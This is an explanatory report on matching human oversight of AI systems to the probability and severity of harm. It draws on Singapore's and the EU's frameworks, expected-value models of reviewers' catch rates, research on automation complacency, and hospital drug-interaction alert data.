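# Does matching human oversight to the probability and severity of harm work when people grow complacent?

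## What is tiered human oversight, and who recommends it?

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an automated system, check what it produces, and can step in or overrule it. Checking takes time and money, so few organisations have a person examine everything a system does. Under tiered oversight, an organisation estimates how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be, then sets the amount of human checking to match. For example, a bank might require a loan officer to sign every mortgage refusal, let software block suspicious card payments while staff watch and can unblock them, and leave the choice of adverts on its website entirely to software.

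The overseer is the person who approves, monitors or corrects the system. An overseer's effectiveness depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the system's real errors that the overseer detects and stops. Choosing a tier determines where people are involved and what powers they have, but the catch rate can still be poor. For example, a hospital can require a pharmacist to review every prescription, but wrong doses can still get through if the pharmacist has stopped reading the prescriptions.

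The phrase "human in the loop" predates current AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm, and in autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, people give feedback that developers use to train the model further. Tiered oversight draws on both the aviation and weapons roles, and tends to treat them as one. Preventing harm is more demanding, because the person has to notice that something is wrong, whereas they can authorise an action by signing a form.

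### Three modes of oversight

Singapore's data protection regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), defined three modes of human oversight in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020), a voluntary guide for companies that deploy AI at scale.

With a **human-in-the-loop**, the AI makes a recommendation, and nothing happens until a person decides. A doctor might use AI to list possible diagnoses for an unfamiliar condition and then choose the diagnosis and the treatment. PDPC says the AI has to supply enough information for an informed decision in this mode, such as the factors it used and their weights.

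With a **human-over-the-loop**, the AI acts while a person monitors it and can take over. The official example is satellite navigation, where the software plans the route and the driver can change it on the way to avoid a traffic jam. The example is loose, since the driver is also steering and can ignore the software. Adaptive cruise control fits better because the car controls its speed and its distance from the car ahead while the driver watches the road, ready to brake.

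In a **human-out-of-the-loop** system, the AI acts and no person can override individual decisions. An online shop's product recommendations usually work this way. People may still review the system's performance afterwards and change it.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on how human involvement fits into the causal chain behind a decision, compares an approver to a gate and a monitor to a switch. A monitored system produces decisions without the person by default, though the person can prevent, modify or override them. When the overseer is away, decisions that need approval wait, while those that are only monitored all go through. Approval is therefore safer as long as the approver reads each decision, because an approver who clicks "yes" without reading lets through everything that an absent monitor would.

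PDPC treats "human-over-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" as synonyms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes a person *on* the loop, who monitors and intervenes on exceptions, from a person *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Below, "human-over-the-loop" has PDPC's sense of monitoring with the power to take over. A manager who sets targets and reads a monthly summary cannot stop an individual bad decision, so under PDPC's definitions that manager's system is human-out-of-the-loop.

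### The probability and severity matrix

PDPC offers a matrix to help organisations choose among the modes. One axis is the probability that a decision harms an individual or an organisation, and the other is the severity of that harm. Each can be high or low, which gives four cells. What counts as harm, and how to calculate its probability and severity, depends on the sector. For example, a hospital will assess the risk of a wrong diagnosis differently from how a clothing shop assesses the risk of a bad suggestion.

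In the worked example, an online shop wants to automate its recommendations of food products. The harm is recommending products that do not meet the customer's needs. Its severity is low, because the customer still decides whether to buy. Its probability could be high or low, depending on how good the system is. PDPC concludes that the shop needs no human intervention in either case, because the severity is low, and advises it to reassess the harm regularly.

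The matrix is easy to misremember as a lookup table, with human-in-the-loop printed in the worst corner and some sensible gradient in between. The actual contents are sparser:

| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | PDPC names no mode | PDPC names no mode |
| **Low severity** | Human-out-of-the-loop (shop example) | Human-out-of-the-loop (shop example) |

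The official guidance therefore specifies a mode of oversight only for systems whose mistakes would do little harm. If a system could do serious harm, whether rarely or often, the organisation has to choose the mode itself by considering the probability and severity of harm.

PDPC also warns against treating probability and severity as the only factors. A footnote adds the nature of the harm (physical or intangible), whether people can reverse it or obtain recourse, and whether it is feasible or even meaningful for a human to take part. PDPC added reversibility and feasibility in the 2020 edition. Reversibility is closely related to severity, since a mistake that people can undo does less damage. Feasibility concerns the overseer rather than the harm, and it can conflict with the matrix. In the same document, PDPC describes algorithmic trading as probably riskier to individuals than product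 recommendations, but gives high-speed trading as a case where a human-in-the-loop is unfeasible. A system can therefore rate higher on risk and still get less human checking because it is fast.

For safety-critical systems, PDPC comes closer to setting a minimum. It considers it prudent to ensure that a person can take control, with enough information from the AI to make meaningful decisions, or can shut the system down safely where human control is impossible. The guide is voluntary, and this advice does not address how likely the person is to act in time.

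Grab, a Singapore-based ride-hailing company, took humans out of the loop for individual matches between drivers and passengers but kept the matching model under continuous review. Reviewing every match would be impractical because the software makes more than 5,000 a minute. If a reviewer needed ten seconds per match, Grab would need over 800 people reviewing at every moment. Grab also judged that a poor match often does little or no harm to life.

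One product can use different modes of human oversight for different decisions, so it makes more sense to ask which mode suits a decision than which suits a system. Suade Labs sells software that helps financial institutions produce regulatory reports. It put a human in the loop to interpret the results, because that takes legal and policy knowledge and an error could be expensive for the client. For tuning the model, it chose a human-over-the-loop, because clients differ on whether they would rather have false alarms or missed problems.

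Later writers have filled in the cells that Singapore left open. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) assign human-in-the-loop oversight to medium- and high-risk uses and monitoring to low-risk ones. They add "human-in-command", in which people keep ultimate authority over the system's objectives. In their examples, which come largely from clinical trials, a researcher confirms the AI's choice of participants, while software processes most reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes the difficult ones to a person. Even in their lowest tier, someone monitors the system, whereas nobody does in Singapore's food shop example. They also quote the policy scholar Ben Green's objection that people cannot perform the oversight that such policies expect of them, but they still recommend tiers.

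### Complacency, bias and fatigue

Writers often use three terms interchangeably to describe how an overseer with the right powers can still fail to catch errors. To see how the terms differ, suppose a hospital's prescribing software suggests doses and warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations.

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate and stakes warrant, usually because it has been reliable. For example, after software has suggested correct doses for months, a doctor who used to recalculate the dose for patients with weak kidneys now only glances at the number. This is complacency even if no patient has been harmed, and it can go unnoticed for as long as the software is right.

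*Automation bias* means following automated advice, or relying on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. For example, a doctor might order ten times the correct dose because the software suggested it, or assume two drugs are safe together because the software didn't flag their interaction. A long record of reliability makes this more likely, but a doctor can also defer to software in the first week of using it simply because it looks authoritative.

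*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to warnings after seeing many of them, most of little use. Suppose prescribing software repeatedly interrupts a doctor with warnings about trivial drug interactions. By the afternoon, the doctor is dismissing each warning within a second, including the one about a lethal combination.

Complacency and bias overlap, since skipping the kidney calculation lets the wrong dose through. Fatigue is easier to distinguish because the doctor ignores software that is right, whereas in the bias example the doctor follows software that is wrong. The difference matters when trying to fix the problem. Adding warnings leaves fewer cases where the doctor wrongly takes the lack of a warning to mean a prescription is safe, but it also creates more interruptions for the doctor to learn to ignore.

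Darapaneni and colleagues also expect oversight to fail differently in each mode. They expect approvers to fail through automation bias and through rubber-stamping when there are many cases, and monitors to fail through fading vigilance and alert fatigue. If they are right, moving a system from one tier to another changes how oversight is likely to fail as well as how much checking is done.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

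In January 2026 Singapore extended its approach to cover AI agents, which are systems that plan several steps towards a goal and take actions such as updating a database or making a payment. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), presents the new guide as building on the one from 2020. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which includes PDPC, developed the guide.

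IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) keeps the two axes but renames them. It treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists factors for assessing each. Impact depends on how much error the field tolerates, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, and whether it can change data or only read it. Reversibility, a footnote in 2020, is now on the main list. Likelihood rises with the complexity of the task, the agent's autonomy, and its exposure to untrusted outside systems.

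That last factor is slightly circular. IMDA explains elsewhere in the guide that an agent's autonomy depends partly on how closely humans are involved. An organisation that rates an agent as low-risk and then relaxes oversight makes the agent more autonomous, which changes one of the inputs to that rating.

In place of three modes, IMDA describes four levels of human involvement:

- The agent proposes and the human operates, approving every step.
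- The agent and the human collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, and the human can take over or pause it at any time.
- The agent operates and the human approves, but the agent stops for approval only when something has failed or the step is critical, for instance wiping a database or paying out more than a fixed limit.
- The agent operates and the human observes. No step needs approval, though someone may audit the actions afterwards.

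Approval of every step is human-in-the-loop. The two middle levels mix modes, since a person must approve some actions and can at most stop the rest. An observer who can interrupt the agent is over the loop, but an auditor who reads the log the next day is not, because the action has already happened.

IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of agents becomes impractical at scale. It proposes requiring human approval at checkpoints: before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent behaves unusually, for instance by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints. This moves tiering from the whole system to the individual action. Whether people read the approval requests has to be judged from evidence on agents.

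IMDA revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) within months. Version 1.5, published in May and updated in June, includes case studies from companies. An especially clear example of tiered oversight is Dayos, an enterprise software company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

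About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier. The agent handles these with the employee who made the request, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30%, such as corrections to how systems connect, need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. Dayos does not let the agent act at all on the remaining 10%, which include security changes, so this most dangerous tier does not depend on a human approver staying vigilant. Excluding the AI in this way is not one of PDPC's three modes. The three scoring questions did not cover the probability of error.

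### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes a version of the principle mandatory by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The legislature therefore does the first sorting by risk, rather than the organisation deploying the system.

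Oversight must also vary with risk within the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider either builds these measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

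Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output. This provision covers only awareness, and a doctor who knows that people over-trust software can still order the wrong dose.

Article 14 leaves the choice between approval and monitoring open, except for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, which is human-in-the-loop oversight with a second human. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Because a false match in these fields could cause someone to lose their liberty or be refused entry to a country, the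 Act's strictest check can be waived in some of the cases where an error would do the most harm.

None of this binds high-risk systems yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. For AI embedded in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. According to the recitals of the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

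*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as countries that already enforce legal requirements for human involvement that are similar to the EU's but less specific.

### Whether anyone must measure the catch rate

Neither Singapore's guidance nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires testing whether human overseers are effective. Singapore's 2020 framework recommends regularly reviewing the chosen mode of oversight, but that review considers the harm rather than the overseer's performance. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system but sets no number or test for effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily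 address. The Act's delayed standards could still supply a test.

Singapore's guidance on agents goes somewhat further. In January 2026 IMDA advised organisations to audit the effectiveness of human oversight regularly, but didn't say how to measure it. In version 1.5 of its guidance, IMDA suggested measuring how often people reject or modify the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue.

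These are easy to collect and better than nothing, but neither measures the catch rate, which is the share of wrong actions that an overseer rejects. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. One overseer rejects exactly those 20. Another also rejects 20, but only 5 of them are wrong. Both have a rejection rate of 2%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second, 25%. A good overseer of a very accurate agent would also have a low rejection rate.

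IMDA calls its rejection measure the "human override rate" and treats a low value as the warning sign. In hospital research, the override rate is the share of alerts after which the clinician proceeds without making the suggested change, and researchers worry when it is high. Both rates measure how often people disagree with a machine, but not who was right. This report uses the hospital meaning from here on.

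To calculate a catch rate, an organisation has to know which of the system's outputs were wrong, including those the overseer let through. It must either have someone independently recheck a sample of approved cases or plant known errors. Dayos does something like this rechecking for its password resets, which no engineer approves. The case study mentions no such audit for the 30% of requests that an engineer signs off, where a catch rate would be most informative.

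## What do the tiers assume about the person who checks?

A small expected-value model shows how much the benefit of human review depends on the catch rate. It uses six quantities, with every harm and cost in the same unit, such as dollars:

- *p* is the probability that the system's decision is wrong, and *s* is the harm that a wrong decision does.
- *d* is the reviewer's catch rate.
- *w* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, and *h* is the harm of overturning one.
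- *c* is the cost of reviewing one decision, which is mostly the reviewer's time.

Without review, the expected harm per decision is:

p·s

With review, it is:

p·s·(1 − d) + (1 − p)·w·h + c

The first term is the harm from errors the reviewer misses, the second is the harm from correct decisions the reviewer spoils, and the third is the cost of reviewing. Review pays when it prevents more harm than it costs:

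p·s·d > (1 − p)·w·h + c

Dividing both sides by p·s gives the lowest catch rate that makes review worthwhile:

d > ((1 − p)·w·h + c) / (p·s)

Singapore's matrix of probability and severity includes p and s but not d. An organisation that chooses a tier from the matrix alone assumes that its reviewers catch enough errors, whatever the tier. PDPC's footnote on feasibility concerns whether a person can take part at all, not how many errors that person would catch.

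Including the human's own error rate is an old idea. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) gave a criterion for whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the costs and benefits of their decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. Recent work on AI often uses a simpler rule. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a system sends an answer to a human when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from a fault. If review costs a fifth of the loss, an answer with a 30% chance of a fault goes to a reviewer, and if review costs two fifths, it doesn't. This rule is the model above with d set to 100% and w set to zero, so it assumes the reviewer never makes a mistake.

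### A hundred thousand decisions

Suppose an insurer's software settles 100,000 claims a year and gets 0.1% of them, or 100, wrong. The insurer has a human in the loop whether its reviewer catches 60% of those errors and leaves 40, or catches 15% and leaves 85.

To see whether review is worth its cost, suppose that each error does $10,000 of harm and each review costs $2. Suppose also that reviewers wrongly overturn 0.5% of the correct decisions, or about 500 a year, and that each of these mistakes does $100 of harm.

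| | No review | Catch rate of 60% | Catch rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that get through | 100 | 40 | 85 |
| Harm from those errors | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $850,000 |
| Harm from overturning correct decisions | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of reviewing | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $650,000 | $1,100,000 |

With these figures, review saves money only if the catch rate is above 25%. At 15%, it is worse than no review. A reviewer who skims would probably also overturn fewer correct decisions and take less time. If those two costs fell to a quarter, the total at a 15% catch rate would be $912,500. Skimming would then be slightly better than no review, but 85 of the 100 errors would still get through.

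Greater severity makes even poor review worthwhile. If each error does $100,000 of harm, the break-even catch rate falls to 2.5%. The reviewer who catches 15% of errors then prevents $1.5 million of harm at a cost of $250,000, but the missed errors still do $8.5 million of harm. Review can therefore be worth paying for even when it doesn't make the system safe.

The catch rate also combines two abilities, noticing an error and knowing what to do about it. A reviewer who notices 80% of errors and correctly resolves 75% of those has a catch rate of 60%. *Human control of AI systems* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of a Rio-to-Paris flight as cases where operators could not identify the cause of a failure or work out how to resolve it.

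*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-assistance programme, varies the second ability separately. AI flags possible payment errors, and human reviewers try to correct them. Raising the reviewers' success rate from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that reached the simulation's target from 17 to 21 with AI-only review, and from 24 to 27 when ordinary review supplemented it. Failed corrections also took up reviewers' time, and they were harder to recover from than errors the AI had missed, because only unflagged cases could get further review.

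### The case for tiers when attention is limited

Ben Green points out that people overseeing systems such as Gmail's spam protection run out of time because they have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

A reviewer with an eight-hour day has 480 minutes, enough to spend 30 seconds on each of 960 cases, or five minutes on each of the riskiest 96 and no time on the other 864. Which is better depends on how quickly a person finds errors and how well the organisation can tell which cases are risky.

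*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory to model how quickly a person finds errors. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. With Lijo's illustrative κ of five minutes, a person who checks for 30 seconds finds 9.5% of errors, and one who checks for five minutes finds 63%.

Suppose the 960 cases contain 20 errors of equal severity. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on every case catches about two of them. If the 96 cases rated riskiest contain half of the errors, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each of those cases catches about six. But if the risk ratings are no better than chance, those 96 cases contain only about two errors and the reviewer catches roughly one, fewer than by glancing at every case. With these numbers, tiering catches more errors when the tenth of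 cases rated riskiest contains more than about 15% of the errors.

That is a low bar, and the formula may even overestimate how much a quick check catches. If a reviewer needs a minute to open a file and understand the case, a 30-second check catches nothing. So an organisation with too few reviewers has a good reason to sort its cases, even crudely.

Reviewing the riskiest cases first is not always best, though. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) derives a rule for a fixed review budget, which is to prioritize the cases where review has the largest expected saving and stop when more review would save nothing. The expected saving accounts for the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose one case carries $100 of expected harm but is hard to check, so a reviewer has a 10% chance of catching an error. Another carries $40 of expected harm, and the reviewer has a 60% chance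 of catching an error. Before the cost of the reviewer's time, reviewing the first case saves $10 on average and reviewing the second saves $24, but sorting by probability and severity would put the first case ahead.

### Why rare, severe errors are the weakest cell

So far, this report has treated the catch rate as fixed, but it probably depends on prevalence, the share of the reviewer's cases that contain a real error.

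*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined the results of earlier experiments on automated alarms and found that people cross-checked the automation more when it performed worse. The more often its alarms were right, the more often people obeyed them without checking (regression coefficient 0.74), and the relationship was similar when it stayed silent (0.89). In Schuler's own experiments, participants used an automated aid to detect threats while doing a separate tracking task. They adjusted to the aid's record from trial to trial and accepted some loss of accuracy to give more attention to the tracking. Some apparent inattention may therefore be a decision about where to direct effort.

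Lijo's model shows why even a perfectly rational reviewer would behave this way. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, it makes sense to check long enough to catch about 92% of errors, but at an error rate of 1% that drops to about 15%. Below 0.85%, checking takes more time on average than it saves. The reviewer is checking as much as the stakes warrant, so this sharp fall in the catch rate isn't automation complacency.

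In the model, a complacent reviewer who believes the system errs one-tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the missed errors. Lijo tested the effect on an AI reviewer that compared figures in short briefs with company filings. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the AI checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. Errors survived in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the AI was given the true rate. The experiment used one AI model and does not show how people would respond.

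If people check less as errors become rarer, the matrix's probability and severity axes should affect attention differently. Suppose 10,000 decisions contain 100 errors, and an organisation sends the 1,000 decisions it considers most likely to be wrong to a reviewer. If those contain 60 of the errors, the reviewer meets an error in about one in 17 cases, rather than one in 100. Sorting by probability makes errors more common in the top tier, which should work against complacency.

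Sorting decisions by severity does not necessarily raise the prevalence of errors. If severity is unrelated to the chance of an error, the 1,000 decisions with the highest stakes still contain about ten errors, or one in every 100. There may be fewer if developers have tested the system most thoroughly where mistakes would do the most harm. If the 1,000 decisions contained only one error, a reviewer who handles 50 a day would see an error about once in 20 working days.

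Tiered oversight is predicted to be weakest for decisions where harm is unlikely but severe. Reviewers of low-severity decisions may be just as inattentive when errors are rare, but the errors they miss do less damage.

The prediction could fail if reviewers keep the stakes in mind. In Lijo's model, raising the time lost to a missed error from 600 minutes to 6,000 lowers the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile from 0.85% to about 0.08%. Lijo also cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people did weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. But a reviewer sees every day how seldom the system is wrong, and may never see what happens when a serious error gets through. Experiments would have to test whether a warning about severity can keep reviewers checking despite that experience.

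When errors become rarer, fewer can get through even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. If a system makes 1,000 errors and its reviewer catches 60%, 400 get through. If the system improves until it makes 100 errors and the catch rate falls to 15%, only 85 get through. A reviewer who stopped checking entirely would miss 100% of errors instead of 40%, which is 2.5 times the share, so in this example cutting errors by more than a factor of 2.5 always leaves fewer missed errors. A smaller improvement can backfire. If the system still makes 600 errors and the catch rate falls to 20%, 480 get through.

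The catch rate may also decline even if the error rate stays the same. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that extended use of AI erodes the critical thinking and practical skills that oversight requires. If so, a catch rate measured when an organisation launches a system will overstate the share of errors people catch later.

### Counting the reviewer twice

In the model, p is the system's error rate before anyone reviews its decisions, but an organisation can easily use the rate after review by mistake. Suppose a system gets 2% of decisions wrong, and a risk assessor assumes that reviewers will catch 90% of those errors. The assessor records a 0.2% probability of harm, which puts the system in the low-probability column, so the organisation removes the reviewers. The probability of harm is now 2%. The reasoning was circular because the rating was low only if the reviewers stayed.

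Keeping the reviewers does not correct the estimate. If they actually catch 15% of errors, 1.7% of decisions are still wrong after review, which is more than eight times the figure on the form.

Part of the difficulty is that people describe successful oversight in the same terms as risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) assess how effective oversight is by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This definition is reasonable, but it gives probability and severity different values before and after oversight, and only the values before oversight can show how much oversight a system needs.

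The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* produces a raw impact score for the risks of automation and a separate mitigation score for how the organisation manages them, so anyone reading the assessment can see the risk before safeguards. In one set of *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a system used in processing claims, the raw score was 30 and the mitigation score was 29. The current score remained 30, which put the system at impact level 1, and that level determined the requirements for human involvement.

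An organisation has to audit many decisions to estimate a low error rate before review. Finding no errors in a sample of n independently checked decisions shows only that the true rate is probably below about 3/n, at 95% confidence, according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). To support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of decisions are wrong, the organisation would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors. The same paper proposes a rule for sending financial documents to human reviewers based on expected loss, but acknowledges that it does not measure how well reviewers perform.

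### Ben Green's objection

The best-known case against relying on human overseers is Green (2021), which surveys 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. These policies commonly restrict fully automated decisions or require that an official keep some discretion. Green argues that the policies depend on abilities people lack. People follow bad advice from algorithms, override good advice, and are poor judges of how accurate an algorithm's predictions are. Training and better explanations do not reliably help.

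The assignment also seems odd because an agency usually adopts an algorithm expecting it to make better decisions than its staff, then relies on the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes. In the model's terms, Green argues that d is low and that w may be substantial.

Green also claims that the oversight requirement itself does harm. It gives the public and the agency a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can point to the official who approved the decision. An official who has to sign hundreds of decisions a day can be blamed for an error they had no realistic chance of noticing. Gaube and colleagues are also concerned about making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

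Others have made similar criticisms of European law. A post on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that the EU's requirements for human involvement may provide only the appearance of oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that, by focusing on the companies providing AI, the Act does not adequately address how design and working context cause automation bias.

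It follows from the model that a poor reviewer can still be worth having, because catching 15% of errors prevents a great deal of harm if the errors are severe enough. This answers Green's claim about ability better than the claim about false security. If an agency would not have used the algorithm without a human signature, weak review should be compared with what the agency would have done without the algorithm, rather than with the same algorithm unreviewed. In that case, the signature may have made things worse.

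Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, dispute how general the failure is. They describe the evidence as mixed and cite cases in which operators did identify errors by automated systems. In their view, overseers are effective when they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation to choose the right action, have enough self-control to carry it out, and intend to reduce the risk. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, and the paper gives the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, making complacency a fault of the job as well as of the person doing it.

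They also describe a design that has improved accuracy on some tasks. The software produces a set of possible answers that is likely to contain the correct one. If the set has only one answer, the software acts alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This is a form of tiering by probability, since people see the cases where the software is least certain.

Gaube and colleagues want to spread oversight across several layers. A radiologist might correct an AI-generated report for one patient, while a system designer watches results across many patients for signs of declining accuracy that no single report would show. The designer's work protects future patients, but someone still has to catch the error in the current report.

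Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are fallible but doesn't think their reliability can be judged in general. People sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes too little, and expertise can change which mistake they make. Laux therefore recommends testing each use separately and designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. One of Laux's six proposed principles is collective decision-making. If two reviewers each catch 15% of errors independently, together they catch only about 28%. If both miss the same errors because both trust the system, the second reviewer adds less.

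Green also wants institutions to do more of the oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only if the public then reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process.

Laux sees much merit in requiring evidence as long as there is a workable standard to test against, such as deaths and injuries. Effects on fundamental rights are harder to test, because people have to agree on what a fair decision would have been before anyone can count the unfair ones the overseer missed.

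## Can harm be rated consistently enough to choose a tier?

The expected-value model takes the probability and severity of harm as given, but someone has to estimate them before an organisation can choose a tier. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe their scheme, which maps rated risk to a mode of oversight, as a process that organisations can repeat across sectors. That only works if different people rate the same system alike. If one assessor rates a system low-risk and another rates it high-risk, the amount of human checking depends on who assessed it.

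Organisations have not been rating AI systems for long, but hospitals have for decades graded drug interactions, in which one medicine changes the effect of another. Prescribing software checks each new prescription against a database of interactions, and the grade helps determine whether the doctor sees a warning and how hard it is to dismiss.

### A drug database with two axes

DelphiCare is a commercial database that the university hospital UZ Brussel used in its prescribing software. *High-priority and low-priority drug-drug interactions* (Cornu, Phansalkar and colleagues, 2018) describes the database's grading scheme as it stood before October 2013. The scheme graded every drug interaction on two scales, much as Singapore's matrix does for AI.

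| Severity | Likelihood of occurrence |
|---|---|
| 1. Contraindicated (do not combine) | Reported: the literature contains evidence of it |
| 2. Contraindicated as a precaution | Expected |
| 3. Monitoring or a change of therapy needed | Not known |
| 4. Monitoring or a change of therapy needed in some cases | Unlikely |
| 5. Precautionary monitoring | |
| 6. No action needed | |

The hospital set its software to warn doctors only about interactions with a severity of 1 or 2 and a likelihood of "Reported". Doctors had to respond to these interruptive alerts before continuing.

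The likelihood scale does not measure how often patients come to harm. An interaction that harms one patient in a million counts as "Reported" if someone has published the case, while a common one that nobody has studied may be "Not known". Under the Brussels settings, neither "Not known" nor "Unlikely" triggered an alert. A new AI system poses a similar problem because it has no record of incidents until people have used it.

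### Fifteen interactions in five hospital systems

Cornu and colleagues compared five record systems in four countries: separate inpatient and outpatient systems in Boston, and one system each in Birmingham, Brussels and Seoul. They checked the systems against 15 drug interactions that a US expert panel had agreed were high priority. Each is between two classes of drug, and together they cover 742 pairs of individual drugs. Most of the data came from 2009 to 2012.

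| System | Interactions with alerts (of 15) | Drug pairs with active alerts (of 742) | Interactions with hard stops | Override rate (alerts that doctors could override) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, inpatient | 15 | 462 | 11 | 80.2% (3,740) |
| Boston, outpatient | 15 | 441 | 12 | 56.7% (6,873) |
| Birmingham | 11 | 111 | 5 | 83.3% (18) |
| Seoul | 11 | 53 | 0 | 76.7% (43) |
| Brussels | 9 | 52 | 0 | 74.9% (215) |

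Different hospitals could treat the same pair of drugs in opposite ways. In Boston, level 1 meant a hard stop, which is an alert that blocks the order and that the person who placed it cannot dismiss. Level 2 meant an interruptive alert, and level 3 meant a notice for information only. Amitriptyline, an antidepressant, combined with selegiline, a drug for Parkinson's disease, was a hard stop in both Boston systems. In Brussels the pair was at level 3, too low to trigger any alert. In Birmingham and Seoul it triggered an alert that the doctor could override.

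Brussels was sometimes stricter. Its DelphiCare system gave its top severity grade to the combination of the antibiotic rifampin and the HIV drug atazanavir, for which Boston's systems showed only an information notice. The combination of the heart drug amiodarone and the malaria drug chloroquine was a hard stop in Birmingham, an interruptive alert in Boston and level 5 in Brussels.

Some grades also changed during the study. In Boston's outpatient system, the combination of the cholesterol drug simvastatin and the antifungal ketoconazole began at level 3 in 2009, rose to level 2 in 2010 and became a hard stop in 2011, although the drugs themselves had not changed. Cornu and colleagues saw only a few such changes, so disagreement between hospitals was a much bigger problem than changes within one.

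Some of the variation has causes other than different views of harm. Birmingham had no alert for the sleeping pill ramelteon because the UK had not licensed it, and doctors there still prescribed most cancer drugs on paper. The research behind the expert list may also have influenced Boston's alerts, which would make them look more complete than the others.

Local settings mattered as much as the database. DelphiCare contained 619 of the 742 pairs, but Brussels had switched on alerts for only 52. Over the study period, its doctors saw 215 alerts for these interactions, out of the 3,648 the database could have produced. Two organisations could therefore agree on every rating but do very different amounts of checking, because they set the thresholds between tiers differently.

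Doctors overrode most of the alerts they were able to override, even though an expert panel had placed these interactions in the top tier of danger. In every system except Birmingham's, at least 70% of the overrides involved a single interaction, between statins and drugs that slow their breakdown. Some of those doctors may have known something about the patient that was not in the database.

### How experts made the priority lists

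The panel that chose the 15 interactions included database vendors, makers of record systems, academic medical centres and regulators. According to *High-priority drug-drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (2012), it started with 31 candidates and considered each interaction's consequences, the strength of the evidence that it occurs, the available alternatives, and its severity levels in existing databases. The list is therefore not a fully independent check on those databases. The panel agreed that patients should never take the listed combinations, but noted that the severity of other interactions may depend on the patient or the timing of doses.

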